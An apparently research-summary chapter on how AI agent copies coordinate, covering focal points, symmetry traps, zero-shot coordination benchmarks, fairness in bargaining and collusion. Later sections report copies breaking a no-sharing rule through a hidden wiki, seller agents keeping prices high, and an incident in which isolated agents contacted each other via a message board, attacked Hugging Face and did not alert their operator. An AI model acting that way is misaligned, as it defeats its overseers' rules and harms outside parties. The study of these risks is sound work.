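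Models also coordinated better with models from their own family. On the Nottingham questions that asked for a match, the Llama models averaged 2.50 and the Qwen models 2.14, compared with 2.18 for people.

Aharon and colleagues also tested a game in which the players' interests partly conflict. Each player has a square on a board and assigns every disc to one player or the other. If both assign a disc to the same player, that player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. One natural focal rule is to give each disc to the nearest player. GPT-oss-120B played much like a program that follows this rule. When it took one side against recorded human choices, the two players earned about 61 points between them, compared with 51 for two people. Two players who each claimed every disc would have lost 42 points in total. (Sellers could use a focal point in the same way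 to settle on a high price, which competition law may forbid.)

### Predicting a copy when the goal is to differ

An agent that wants to avoid its copy could try to predict the copy's choice and choose something else. If two copies each have to take a ball from a table and both notice the red one first, each predicts that the other will take red, so each takes blue. If they both think one step further, they both predict blue and take red. When two exact copies are deterministic, a copy that avoids the choice it predicts for the other will always have predicted wrongly, because both copies make the same choice.

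Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, call this kind of failure a *symmetry trap*. In their main test, two agents had to take eight targets in ten steps without communicating. Some targets had to be divided, so an agent took one only if the other agent chose a different target in that step. Others had to be shared, so the agents took one only if both chose it at once. Both agents ran on Qwen3.5-35B, and their prompts differed only in one line, which called one agent the leader and the other the follower.

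| Share of games completed | Targets to divide | Targets to share | Some of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the most useful next move | 41% | 97% | 57% |
| Predict the other agent, then respond | 73% | 87% | 54% |
| Work out a division of labour from the scene | 99% | 100% | 99% |

Agents that tried to predict each other got better at dividing targets, although most of their predictions were wrong. They correctly predicted the other agent's choice 34% of the time on the first step and 31% after that, even though they could then see its earlier moves. A wrong prediction still helps if it sends the two agents to different targets. When the agents had to share targets, their predictions were right about 92% of the time, but agents that made no predictions did better.

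A small difference in what two copies see can also lead them to make different choices. When the researchers showed each agent the targets in a different order, agents that simply chose the next move completed 95% of the games in which they had to divide the targets between them, up from 41%. They completed none of the games in which they had to choose the same target, because each took the one at the top of its own list.

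### Random numbers, roles and names

The method in the last row of the table uses the agents' similarity to help them choose different actions. The prompt asks each agent to work out whether a target needs one agent or both, then divide the work and take the part that fits its role. For example, both agents might sort the balls alphabetically by colour, with the leader taking the first ball and the follower the second. The agents have to agree on the rule, which copies do well, and their roles then determine which part each takes. When both agents saw the same list, they followed its order in 94% of their decisions. When the lists differed, they sorted the names in over 60% of decisions, since both could work out that order independently.

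Yuan and colleagues then kept this prompt and changed only what distinguished the two agents. These are the results with targets to divide:

| What distinguished the agents | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7% | 12.7% | 11.3% |
| The labels A0 and A1 | 92.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| The labels "leader" and "follower" | 100% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

Labels are not enough if the agents don't use them. In an earlier test at temperature 0, agents were labelled leader and follower but not told to divide the work, and they never finished a game. Both went for the same obvious target, and after a collision both changed their choices in the same way.

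Real random choice would have worked well here, even though randomness looks useless in this table. If both agents choose uniformly among eight targets, they pick different ones with probability 7/8. They then choose among six targets, then four, then two, so the chance of finishing without a collision is 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 27%. Since they have ten steps and need only four, they can collide six times and still finish, which they would do about 98% of the time. The models finished far less often, because raising the temperature doesn't make a model choose uniformly. An owner who wants copies to choose at random should give them a random number generator and make sure that it doesn't give every copy the same number.

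Random choice has two drawbacks. It makes it harder to share a target, and collisions become more likely as the group grows. Yuan and colleagues show that if *N* agents draw from the same probabilities over *K* targets, the chance that all of them choose different targets is at most:

(1 − 1/*K*) × (1 − 2/*K*) × … × (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*)

If five agents each pick one of five targets at random, the chance that they all pick different targets is less than 4%. In Anthropic's experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branches of the code the same name. If each agent had drawn a name at random from 1,000 possible names, there would still have been a 36% chance that at least two chose the same one. With a million names, the chance would have been about 0.04%. Numbering the agents and having each put its number in the branch name would be simpler and would rule out duplicates.

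One owner can easily number its own agents, but copies that work for different owners may have nobody to assign roles. In the hiring example, the agent whose firm comes first alphabetically could read the CVs while the other reads the cover letters. This works only if each agent knows the other firm's name and thinks of the same rule. Copies are more likely than dissimilar agents to think of the same rule, but the researchers assigned the roles in these experiments, so the experiments didn't test how well agents with different owners would assign roles themselves.

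Using different models can also break the symmetry, but in these tests it helped less than a label. Yuan and colleagues paired Qwen3.5-35B with Gemma-4-26B and had each simply choose its next move. The pair completed 53% of the games with targets to divide, compared with 41% for two copies of Qwen and 49% for two copies of Gemma. Mixing models can also cause problems if they learned different conventions in training.

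### Larger groups

Matching also gets harder in larger groups. If each agent chooses the shared target with probability 0.95, two agents both choose it 90% of the time, all five in a group of five choose it 77% of the time, and all twenty in a group of twenty choose it only 36% of the time. A habit reliable enough for a pair of copies may therefore fail in a large team. With two to five agents, the division-of-labour prompt kept success close to 100%, while every other method got worse as the team grew when targets had to be shared.

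Yuan and colleagues also tested groups in GovSim, a simulation in which agents harvest from a common resource, such as a fishery, that collapses if they take too much. Five copies using the division-of-labour prompt kept the resource going for an average of 85% of the 12 rounds. Copies that predicted each other kept it going for only 32%, because each expected the others to take a lot and so took more itself.

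Predicting everyone also becomes impractical as the group grows. In a group of 100, agents using one prediction method tried to name nearly all of the other 99, and 48% of their decisions were lost because the responses ran too long or the software couldn't read them.

With 100 agents, the harvest also becomes a divergence problem. The resource can support half a unit per agent, but agents can take only whole units. Half of them must therefore take one unit each while the other half take nothing, and identical agents with no labels have no way to decide which half they are in.

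## What goes wrong when agents built separately must work together?

Copies can coordinate through shared habits, even arbitrary ones. Agents built separately have their own habits, so a method that never fails between copies may fail between them. In *zero-shot coordination*, an agent has to work with a partner it never trained with and has no prior agreement with. The two designers may agree on a general training method, but not on how to play a particular game.

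### The lever game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) illustrated the problem in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without talking. If they pull the same lever, both get its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers have a reward of 1, and the tenth has a reward of 0.9.

Suppose an agent learns this game in self-play. At first both copies pull levers at random. Eventually both happen to pull, say, the fourth lever and get 1. Training makes that choice more likely, so they match on it more often, until they pull it every time. They now earn the highest possible payoff and have no reason to try anything else.

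Another agent, trained the same way from a different random start, may settle on the seventh lever. When two such agents meet, the chance that both learned the same lever is 1/9, so they average 0.11. They would have got 0.9 every time by pulling the tenth lever, which agents that have never trained together can both single out because it is the only one that differs from the rest. The tenth lever would be the better choice even if its reward were only 0.12. Self-play steers agents away from it because an agent paired with its own copy can get 1 from any other lever.

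Before each practice game, Other-Play randomly relabels whatever is interchangeable, here the nine equal levers, for one of the two players. An agent that always pulls the fourth lever now has a partner that is equally likely to pull any of the nine, so it averages 0.11. The relabelling doesn't affect the tenth lever, so an agent that always pulls it gets 0.9. Hedging doesn't help, because an agent that pulls the tenth lever half the time and one of the others otherwise averages 0.9 × 1/4 + 1/9 × 1/4, or about 0.25.

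Researchers have mostly studied this problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and must play cards in the right order. They can give a limited number of hints, each naming a colour or a number, so good players attach extra meanings to hints, such as "play your newest card". Agents trained through self-play develop excellent private codes of this kind. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents from a standard self-play method average 24.53 with their own copies but 15.63 with agents from other runs of the same training.

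Other-Play discourages such codes by relabelling the colours. If "red" means "play" and "blue" means "discard", the code stops working once the partner sees different colours. But the designer has to know in advance which parts of a game are interchangeable, which is hard to work out in many games. A later method, which encourages agents to choose more randomly during training, raised the Hanabi score for agents from separate training runs playing together to 24.43.

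### A cat, a dog and a light bulb

Language models can play a new game from a written description, without training on it, so they may not need private codes. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine very simple games. In some tests a model chose each move itself, and in others it wrote, in one attempt, a program that could play either role.

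In one of the games, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, on the other side of a wall, has to guess which. The team gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off without losing points. She can also remove the wall, which loses the team 5 points but lets Bob see the animal. Either player can instead end the game for a small, certain payoff.

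Removing the wall guarantees a score of 5. Using the light scores 10 if Alice and Bob give it the same meaning and −10 if they give it opposite meanings. If they agree with probability *p*, using the light scores 20*p* − 10 on average, which is more than 5 only when *p* is above 75%. Strangers have no reason to expect *p* to be above 50%.

The programs mostly used the light. The table shows their average scores.

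| Model that wrote the program | With a copy of the program | With another program by the same model | With programs by other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |

Each figure in the middle column is rough because it comes from only three pairs of programs. Still, sharing weights was clearly not enough for Claude and DeepSeek to coordinate with their own copies, since their programs often used opposite codes. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were consistent with themselves, but this did not make them better at working with other models.

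Models that chose their own moves had similar trouble. In one game, two models each described an arbitrary choice as the natural one. Gemini 3 Pro noted that it had no inherent reason to prefer either code, then turned on the light to mean "cat". GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took the light as a warning and guessed "dog".

Some models couldn't coordinate even with copies of themselves. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75. GPT-5.2 did better, because as Alice it removed the wall about 75% of the time. But when the researchers told it that Bob was an identical copy, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time and turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob couldn't tell from the light which animal Alice had seen.

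Stronger models did not reliably do better. Qwen3-14B, a small model, nearly always removed the wall, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking always turned on the light. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall in none of its games at low reasoning effort and in 74% at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol never removed it in more than 11% of games.

### When names help and when they hurt

Many of the programs derived their codes from names. Sorting both lists alphabetically is a sensible way to find a focal point, but the programs disagreed about the order. Some paired "cat" with "on", while others treated off and on as 0 and 1 and so paired "cat" with "off". Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since in German the dog (*Hund*) comes before the cat (*Katze*).

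In another of the games, a simplified version of Hanabi, the players could take a safe payoff of 8 or try for 10 with one of two equally good codes. Nearly all the programs matched A with 1 and C with 2, following alphabetical order, so programs written by different models averaged 9.53. An agent trained with Other-Play would have taken the safe 8, because it can't use names.

Hayler and colleagues adapted this game from an older one that should be easier, because only the reverse code can always earn 10. But when they also tested the older game, some programs still followed the alphabet, and programs written by different models averaged only 6.48. The same conflict appeared in a lever game where one lever paid slightly more than the rest and another had a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the better-paying lever and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, though either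 rule would have worked if everyone had followed it.

### A shared definition of good coordination

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a *coordination-friendly definition*, a short text that all their agents receive. Their version tells an agent to avoid any signal that it could replace with an equally good one, and any division of roles that the players could just as well swap. The text doesn't mention details of any particular game, so developers could agree on it without knowing which games their agents will play.

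In the cat and dog game, the definition solved the problem for models that chose their own moves. The researchers paired Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 in all 16 combinations, including each model with a copy of itself. With the definition, every combination averaged exactly 5. Showing the models examples of good coordination in other games worked much less well.

However, the definition can make agents too cautious. In a ten-round version of the game, players can use an early round to establish a code and then earn up to 10 a round. Without the definition, two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged a total of 95.80. With it, they took the safe 5 every round and finished with 50.

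Avoiding arbitrary roles also causes trouble when one agent has to go first. In one game, two players must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. When copies of Grok played each other, the definition prevented collapses, but the share of games that failed rose from 14% to 30% because each player waited for the other. Similarly, a 2024 video shows two Waymo cars both holding back at a narrow passage. For programs, the definition helped in the cat and dog game and the game with the arrow, but made little difference elsewhere.

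### Coding agents that do much better

Chirra's team reached a far more optimistic result than Hayler's study, using newer models and a different set-up. Most of the team work in the same Oxford laboratory as Hayler, and two also worked on Hayler's study. Each model ran as a *coding agent*, with standard tools for writing, running and revising programs. Given a description of a game, it had up to two hours to write a program that would play well with programs from independent runs. It could test its program only in self-play. The wording of the instructions varied from run to run, so that programs couldn't match just because their prompts were identical.

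One test was Overcooked V2, a cooking game in which partners gain 20 points for delivering the right dish and lose 20 for the wrong one. In most kitchens, only one player can see the recipe. In the "demonstration" kitchens, the other player can work it out by watching which ingredients go into the pot. In the "grounded" kitchens, players can lose 5 points to press a button that reveals the recipe. In the "test-time" kitchens, players have to develop a code during the game, using the results of their deliveries.

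The table shows average scores. All columns of figures except the first give scores for partners from separate runs of the same method or model.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, with a copy | Ordinary self-play, separate runs | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demonstration, wide | 195 | 40 | 62 | 211 | 203 |
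| Grounded, simple | 154 | −55 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded, ring | 164 | −12 | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-time, simple | 145 | −81 | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | 194 | −30 | 23 | 177 | 218 |

Programs by different models also worked well together, and Astra and Fable made the best mixed pair.

The other main test was Yokai, a cooperative game of sorting face-down cards. In the nine-card version with imperfect memory, Fable's programs scored 6.9 when paired across separate runs, and Astra's scored 6.5. Pairs of people had averaged 5.7 in an earlier study of 25 games, and Other-Play scored 0. With sixteen cards and perfect memory, both models' programs scored 8.0, while agents trained by standard self-play scored 0 even when paired with copies of themselves.

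Memory can't account for most of the result, although the models might have remembered these benchmarks from their training text. The Claude models could name all six kitchens, but Astra couldn't name any, and its programs still beat every earlier method. On two new kitchens that the researchers designed, Astra scored 66 and 77 across separate runs, compared with 31 and 36 for ordinary self-play.

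### Why the two studies disagree

Chirra and colleagues credit both stronger models and the chance to test and revise programs. To check this, they had three models write programs in a single attempt, as Hayler and colleagues had done. Astra's untested programs still beat the best methods based on conventional training in nine of ten games, and beat the tested and revised programs of a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in all ten. Revision improved scores across separate runs in 25 of 30 comparisons, but the choice of model seems to matter more.

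This doesn't explain the behavior of GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in both studies. It rarely removed the wall in the cat and dog game. Yet in the simple grounded kitchen, where a button serves the same purpose, its untested programs scored 130 both with copies and across separate runs. One reason may be that removing the wall deducts half of what a correct guess earns, while using the button deducts a quarter of what a correct dish earns. Writing a plan for both players may also lead to different choices from playing one move as Alice.

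The instructions may also have helped. Chirra and colleagues told every coding agent not to rely on private conventions or assume particular roles, much as Hayler's definition does. When they instead asked for the highest score in self-play, the stronger models scored higher with their own copies, but they also had a larger gap between those scores and their scores with agents from separate runs. More capable models are better at whichever kind of coordination their developer asks for, including coordination that relies on private conventions.

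In Hanabi, coding agents still do worse than conventionally trained agents, except when paired with a partner that wasn't trained by the conventional method. The table includes two such partners: a bot trained on games between people and the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows written conventions that people use.

| Agent | With a copy | Separate runs | Bot trained on human games | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
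| Ordinary self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with more random choices | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Fable's programs | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Fable's programs, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by Fable's programs | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

The second row shows a weakness in how researchers usually measure zero-shot coordination. Agents from separate runs of one method can work together almost perfectly because they share the method, yet still fail with all other agents. The last row is more encouraging. The Will-Hanabi bot scores 21.05 with its own copy and did slightly better with a partner that had a completely different design but the same written conventions.

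### Cooperative agents with different ideas of fairness

In all of these games, the partners share one score. When two agents' interests partly conflict, both can want to cooperate and still disagree about which outcome is fair. Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) call this *normative disagreement* in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*.

Suppose two firms' agents have to divide 100 from a joint project, and one firm paid 60% of the costs. Each agent demands a share without communicating with the other. If the two demands add up to 100 or less, each agent gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing. Reasonable rules include splitting the money equally and splitting it in proportion to what each firm paid.

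| Row's rule | Column's rule | Demands | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| Proportional | Proportional | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 |
| Equal | Proportional | 50 and 40 | 50 and 40 |
| Proportional | Equal | 60 and 50 | 0 and 0 |

Copies that share a rule always divide the full 100. If two agents follow different rules and chance decides which firm each represents, they share 90 half the time and nothing the other half, for an average of 45, even though neither asks for more than its own rule says is fair.

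An agent that recognised both rules could demand the smaller of the two shares they would give it, 50 as Row or 40 as Column, and so never clash with an agent that follows either rule. But a partner that knew this could always claim to believe in the rule that gives it more, or invent a new one. Stastny and colleagues found that policies able to adapt to several norms cooperated more, but still had to trade off agreement with more partners against protection from exploitation.

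Generosity alone doesn't solve the problem either. In one of the games that Affonso used, the two players, Row and Column, get something only if they choose the same option. One option gives 10 to Row and 7 to Column, and the other gives 7 to Row and 10 to Column. They get nothing if both insist on their own favourite, but also if both give way.

Affonso's 25 models also played the demand game, but without any history that could entitle a player to more than half. Against other models, their average demands were between 32% and 51% of the total, so two players' demands were more likely to leave part of the total unclaimed than to exceed it. If two agents each demand 32%, for example, 36% goes unclaimed. How much a model demanded had little to do with how often it cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, so an owner can't use an agent's record of cooperation to predict how it will bargain. A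 test in which an equal split is the obvious answer also won't show what an agent does when two rules for dividing the total conflict.

### Do models cooperate more with their own kind?

Affonso had 16 of the models, mostly cheaper ones, play the prisoner's dilemma in every pairing, including with their own copies. Each pair played five games of ten rounds. Most models cooperated with other models about as often as with their copies, or less often.

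A likely explanation for the difference is that models respond to how their partners behave. Loyalty can't explain it, because the prompt said only that the model was playing "another player". Across the cooperation games, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 68.5% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 5.1% after its partner had defected. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated under any circumstances. At those rates, Haiku would cooperate with Nano in only about 6% of rounds after the first. Haiku can do better with a copy, which at least sometimes cooperates, but Nano does badly with its own copy too. Being paired with a copy is therefore an advantage only if the model is already fairly cooperative.

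Some differences between models appear only at the end of a game. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth and last round, when its partner could no longer punish a defection. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth. The two models never met, because Affonso tested the most capable models only against fixed programs such as tit for tat. If they had met and kept to those rates, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Gemini would have averaged about 3.3 in the last round and Claude 0.4. Two copies of Claude would have averaged about 2.4 each.

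### Which strategies spread?

Owners may also change their agents' strategies after seeing which ones earn the most. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, using a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies each. Each strategy ran as a program that responded to the other player's past moves but did not read its code. The researchers never mixed the two models' strategies in one population, so the differences between players came from their instructions, not their weights.

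Each population had 12 players. Everyone played everyone else for 1,000 rounds, and then a copy of one player, usually a high earner, replaced another player chosen at random. This continued until all 12 had the same attitude. If attitude made no difference, each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its share of the starting population.

When populations started with equal shares of each type of player, aggressive players took over in 14% of the ChatGPT-4o populations and 4% of the Claude populations, below the 33% expected by chance. Aggressive players scored poorly because the cooperative strategies retaliated. Cooperative ChatGPT-4o players averaged 3.00 a round against each other, while an aggressive player averaged 2.09 against a cooperative one.

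The result depended on the starting mix of players. When eight of the 12 began as aggressive, aggressive players took over in 66% of the ChatGPT-4o populations, almost exactly what chance would predict. No attitude had an advantage at that mix, since all three averaged 1.94 a round. Cooperative players earned less than aggressive ones against aggressive opponents (1.55 versus 1.81), but made up the difference in their few games with other cooperative or neutral players. In Claude populations with the same starting mix, aggressive players averaged 1.51 and cooperative ones 1.84, and aggressive players took over only 36% of the time.

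Mistakes made cooperation harder to sustain. When the researchers gave every move a 10% chance of being reversed, the average payoff between two cooperative Claude players fell from 2.99 to 2.07, because a single accidental defection could set off a long run of retaliation. In one set of Claude populations, whose strategies the model had criticised and rewritten, aggressive takeovers from an equal start rose from 16% to 37%. Willis and colleagues suggest that accidents disguise aggression, since partners can no longer be sure that a defection was deliberate.

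## Does likeness make collusion more likely?

*Collusion* means that agents coordinate for their own ends against the purpose or rules of the people who deployed them. Economists also use the word for sellers that together keep prices high at their customers' expense, which may be what the sellers' owners want. In both cases, a group gains by cooperating while someone outside it loses, but each member may gain more if it stops cooperating. A seller can undercut the others, and an agent helping to break a rule can report the rest. Whatever helps agents cooperate can therefore help them collude.

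*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives the payoffs for a simulated market with four sellers, each of which pays 1 to make a unit. If they compete, they charge 1.33 and each earns a profit of 0.08 per period. If all four charge 2.05, as a monopolist would, each earns 0.20. But if one of them cuts its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 and the other three earn 0.08 each. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler model with two sellers, in which the payoffs rank in the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma. A seller earns the most by undercutting a colluding rival, less if both collude, less still if both compete, and the least if it keeps its price high while the rival undercuts it.

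If Lee's four sellers were deterministic exact copies and one cut its price, the others would make the same cut. Lee's demand formula implies that each would then earn 0.12, less than at the original price of 2.05, so a seller that reasons like an evidential decision theorist would not cut. If the other three might either all match the cut at the same moment or all hold their prices, cutting lowers the seller's expected profit when the chance that they match it is above about 64%. Sellers that meet repeatedly can also punish a cut later, so they don't have to be alike to collude.

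Colluders also have to coordinate on the same choice, such as a price or a meeting place. Copies are good at this, and the largest experiment on collusion among copies tests almost only this ability.

### A quiz with forbidden answers

In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) had groups of 2 to 128 copies of a model take a four-question quiz. Each question asked what share of workers in a particular US state had construction jobs. The researchers made up the answers, so the models couldn't know them from training. Each copy had private notes with two of the four answers, and half the copies had the answer to each question. The prompt forbade sharing answers or using anyone else's, and it didn't mention that the other players were copies.

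Anyone taking the quiz can read and edit a wiki. It has no search box or list of pages, so a copy can open a page only by typing its exact title. In each round, a copy may add a note to one page and then read one page. A copy without the answer can find it only by choosing the same title as a copy that posted it. The *collusion rate* is the share of missing answers that copies get right after reading them in another copy's note.

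| Model | 2 copies | 16 copies | 128 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 34% | 73% | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 58% | 87% |
| Qwen3-4B | 24% | 38% | 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 22% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 3% | 13% |
| Average | 17% | 39% | 56% |

Larger groups did worse in the coordination games where every agent had to choose the same target. Here they do better, because one matching page is enough. If each copy that has the answer posts it under a given title with probability 0.3, a copy that looks under that title finds the answer 30% of the time when one copy has it and 94% of the time when eight do. The measured rates rise more slowly, partly because a copy that looks under an unusual title may find nothing even in a large group.

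The models differ mainly in how often their copies post. Copies of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B posted their answers in 86% to 96% of rounds, while copies of Qwen3-32B did so in 3% to 7%. When copies of Qwen3-32B wrote something, their titles matched at least as often as those of Qwen3-8B's copies.

Tan and colleagues compared 14 models in groups of 16 and found that models with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, didn't collude more. When a rule forbade collusion, collusion fell as scores rose, but mainly because the four Claude models in the comparison rarely broke the rule. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never broke it. When the researchers removed the rule, the same copies settled on one title and passed on 55% of the missing answers, which shows that they could coordinate and that the rule had stopped them.

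The rule against sharing reduced it in eight of the 14 models. Two models shared more with the rule, possibly because the prompt mentioned sharing. One of them, Gemma, had a sharing rate of 73% with the rule and 62% without it.

The researchers also told the copies about each other, describing them in one prompt as "other instances of the same agent" and in another as copies with the same weights and instructions. The second, stronger wording raised Gemma's collusion rate over the first by 18 percentage points in groups of four and 11 points in groups of eight, but made little difference in groups of 16 or more. Gemma's copies nearly all wrote under the same title with either wording, so the stronger wording affected whether they posted but not where. Most of the effect on posting disappeared when the researchers told groups of four that there were 64 copies.

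The quiz involves little of the temptation to defect that makes price collusion hard to sustain. Posting an answer doesn't hurt the copy that posts it, and no copy can benefit from reporting the others. The experiment therefore shows how easily copies find each other and how far they obey a rule, but not whether they would keep cooperating if they could gain by defecting.

### What happens in a mixed group

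Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 27B favour different titles. For a question about Kansas, Qwen's most common title is "Kansas construction occupation share", which Gemma never uses. Gemma writes "Kansas Construction Employment Share" 76% of the time, and Qwen does so less than 4% of the time. Two copies of Qwen choose the same title with probability 0.30 and two copies of Gemma with probability 0.64, but a Qwen copy and a Gemma copy do so with probability only 0.054. (These are agreement rates for titles.)

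In an evenly mixed group, two agents drawn at random are both Qwen a quarter of the time, both Gemma a quarter of the time, and one of each half the time. They therefore choose the same title with probability:

0.25 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.054 = 0.26

The chance of a match averages (0.30 + 0.64)/2 = 0.47 across the two unmixed groups, so mixing the models nearly halves it. Mixing reduces collusion by less than that, especially in larger groups.

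| Evenly mixed group | Collusion rate | Average of the two unmixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| 4 agents | 29.5% | 44.5% |
| 8 agents | 44.8% | 55.5% |
| 16 agents | 59.8% | 65.8% |

The gap narrows because each model's copies still collude among themselves, much as a smaller unmixed group would. In the mixed group of eight, the Qwen copies colluded 39.8% of the time, compared with 36.9% for four Qwen copies on their own. A mixed group of four divides by model into pairs, which seldom collude, while a mixed group of 16 divides into two groups of eight, which often do. Mixing also offers no advantage over using only Qwen, the less collusive model. Sixteen Qwen copies colluded 58.4% of the time, slightly less than the mixed group of 16.

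Models from the same developer don't necessarily make similar choices. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B choose the same title with probability 0.027, half as often as Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma do. Qwen3-32B matches Gemma more often (0.45) than it matches its own copies (0.36), though this estimate relies on fewer than 200 titles because Qwen3-32B writes so little. An owner who wants agents that don't choose the same title by accident would have to compare their choices, because the developers' names could be misleading.

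### How large groups set a precedent

In small groups, copies collude mostly because they have the same habits. Tan and colleagues measured how each model behaved in pairs, then predicted the collusion rates of larger groups by assuming that the copies act independently. For groups of 4 to 16, the median error was no more than 2 percentage points. But in groups of 32 or more, four of the five models colluded more than predicted. With 128 copies, Gemma's collusion rate was 93%, compared with a predicted 79%, and Qwen3-8B's was 87%, compared with a predicted 75%.

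An option can stand out as a focal point before anyone has acted, or it can stand out because agents see that others have chosen it. David Lewis called the second case *precedent* in his 1969 book *Convention*. On a busy wiki page, each copy can read what dozens of others wrote, and this affects the two models differently.

Gemma's copies are more willing to post after reading a page with more notes. Copies that read a page in the first round and first held an answer in the second posted that answer 38% of the time if the page had 16 to 31 notes, and 68% of the time if it had 32 to 63. To check that the page was the cause, the researchers gave pairs of copies a real page from a game with 64 copies. Posting among the pairs rose from 20% to 63%, close to the 67% in the 64-copy game.

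In another test, notes that gave a copy of Gemma the answer it needed raised posting from 19% to 42%, but the same notes about a different state raised it to 65%, so the copies don't seem to have been returning a favour. The researchers conclude that the copies took the notes as a sign of what everyone there was doing.

With Qwen3-8B, large groups differ from pairs in that fewer copies give up on the wiki and guess. In pairs, 72 copies that held an answer in the first round saw only their own note on a page, and 23 of them later gave up. None of the 28 that had seen another copy's note did. In a large group, hardly any copy is the only one with a note on a page, and the share that gave up fell from 23% in pairs to 1% with 128 copies.

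Agents don't need to be alike for precedent to influence them. Tan and colleagues had Gemma, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120B each rewrite the same set of notes, and showed all the versions to all three models. Gemma's versions had the most influence on every reader, or tied for the most. After adjusting for how persuasive each writer was in general, the models responded slightly less to their own versions than to the others'. In the quiz, dissimilar agents seldom influence each other because they seldom find each other's pages. On a wiki with a search box, they would not have to guess page titles, so mixing models would probably do less to prevent collusion.

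### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a message board, and about 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 95% of the agents involved ran on one unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, a handful considered alerting OpenAI, but none did.

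Copies colluded on a large scale here, but the episode is little evidence of whether likeness caused the collusion. The agents could talk, so they didn't have to infer each other's choices. Many had impossible tasks, which gave them a common aim and little to lose by helping others. One reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." A researcher also told the investigators that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's agents took part too, so agents didn't need to share the main model's weights to join. Wijk and colleagues analysed only agents that used the board, so we can't tell from their data whether copies of the main model were more likely to join than other agents. When agents looked for others like themselves, they sometimes looked for "exact duplicates", meaning agents with the same task.

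### Do sellers on the same model charge more?

Studies of simulated markets compare copies with dissimilar agents directly, and in these markets a seller can gain by defecting. Language models can keep prices high, and *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) reports prices up to 200% above the equilibrium level when models decided how much each firm would produce. Collusion generally breaks competition law only if the firms have an agreement, so sellers that reach a high price without communicating may not be breaking the law.

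Lee used four models in the four-seller market: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. Each was the cheapest its developer offered and ran with reasoning set to the minimum. Each seller was to maximise its long-run profit, knew everyone's past prices and couldn't send messages. Lee ran each kind of market 20 times, for 200 periods each time. The collusion index in the table is 0 if the sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 if they earn the monopoly profit.

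| Sellers | Collusion index | Average of the same-model markets | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 |
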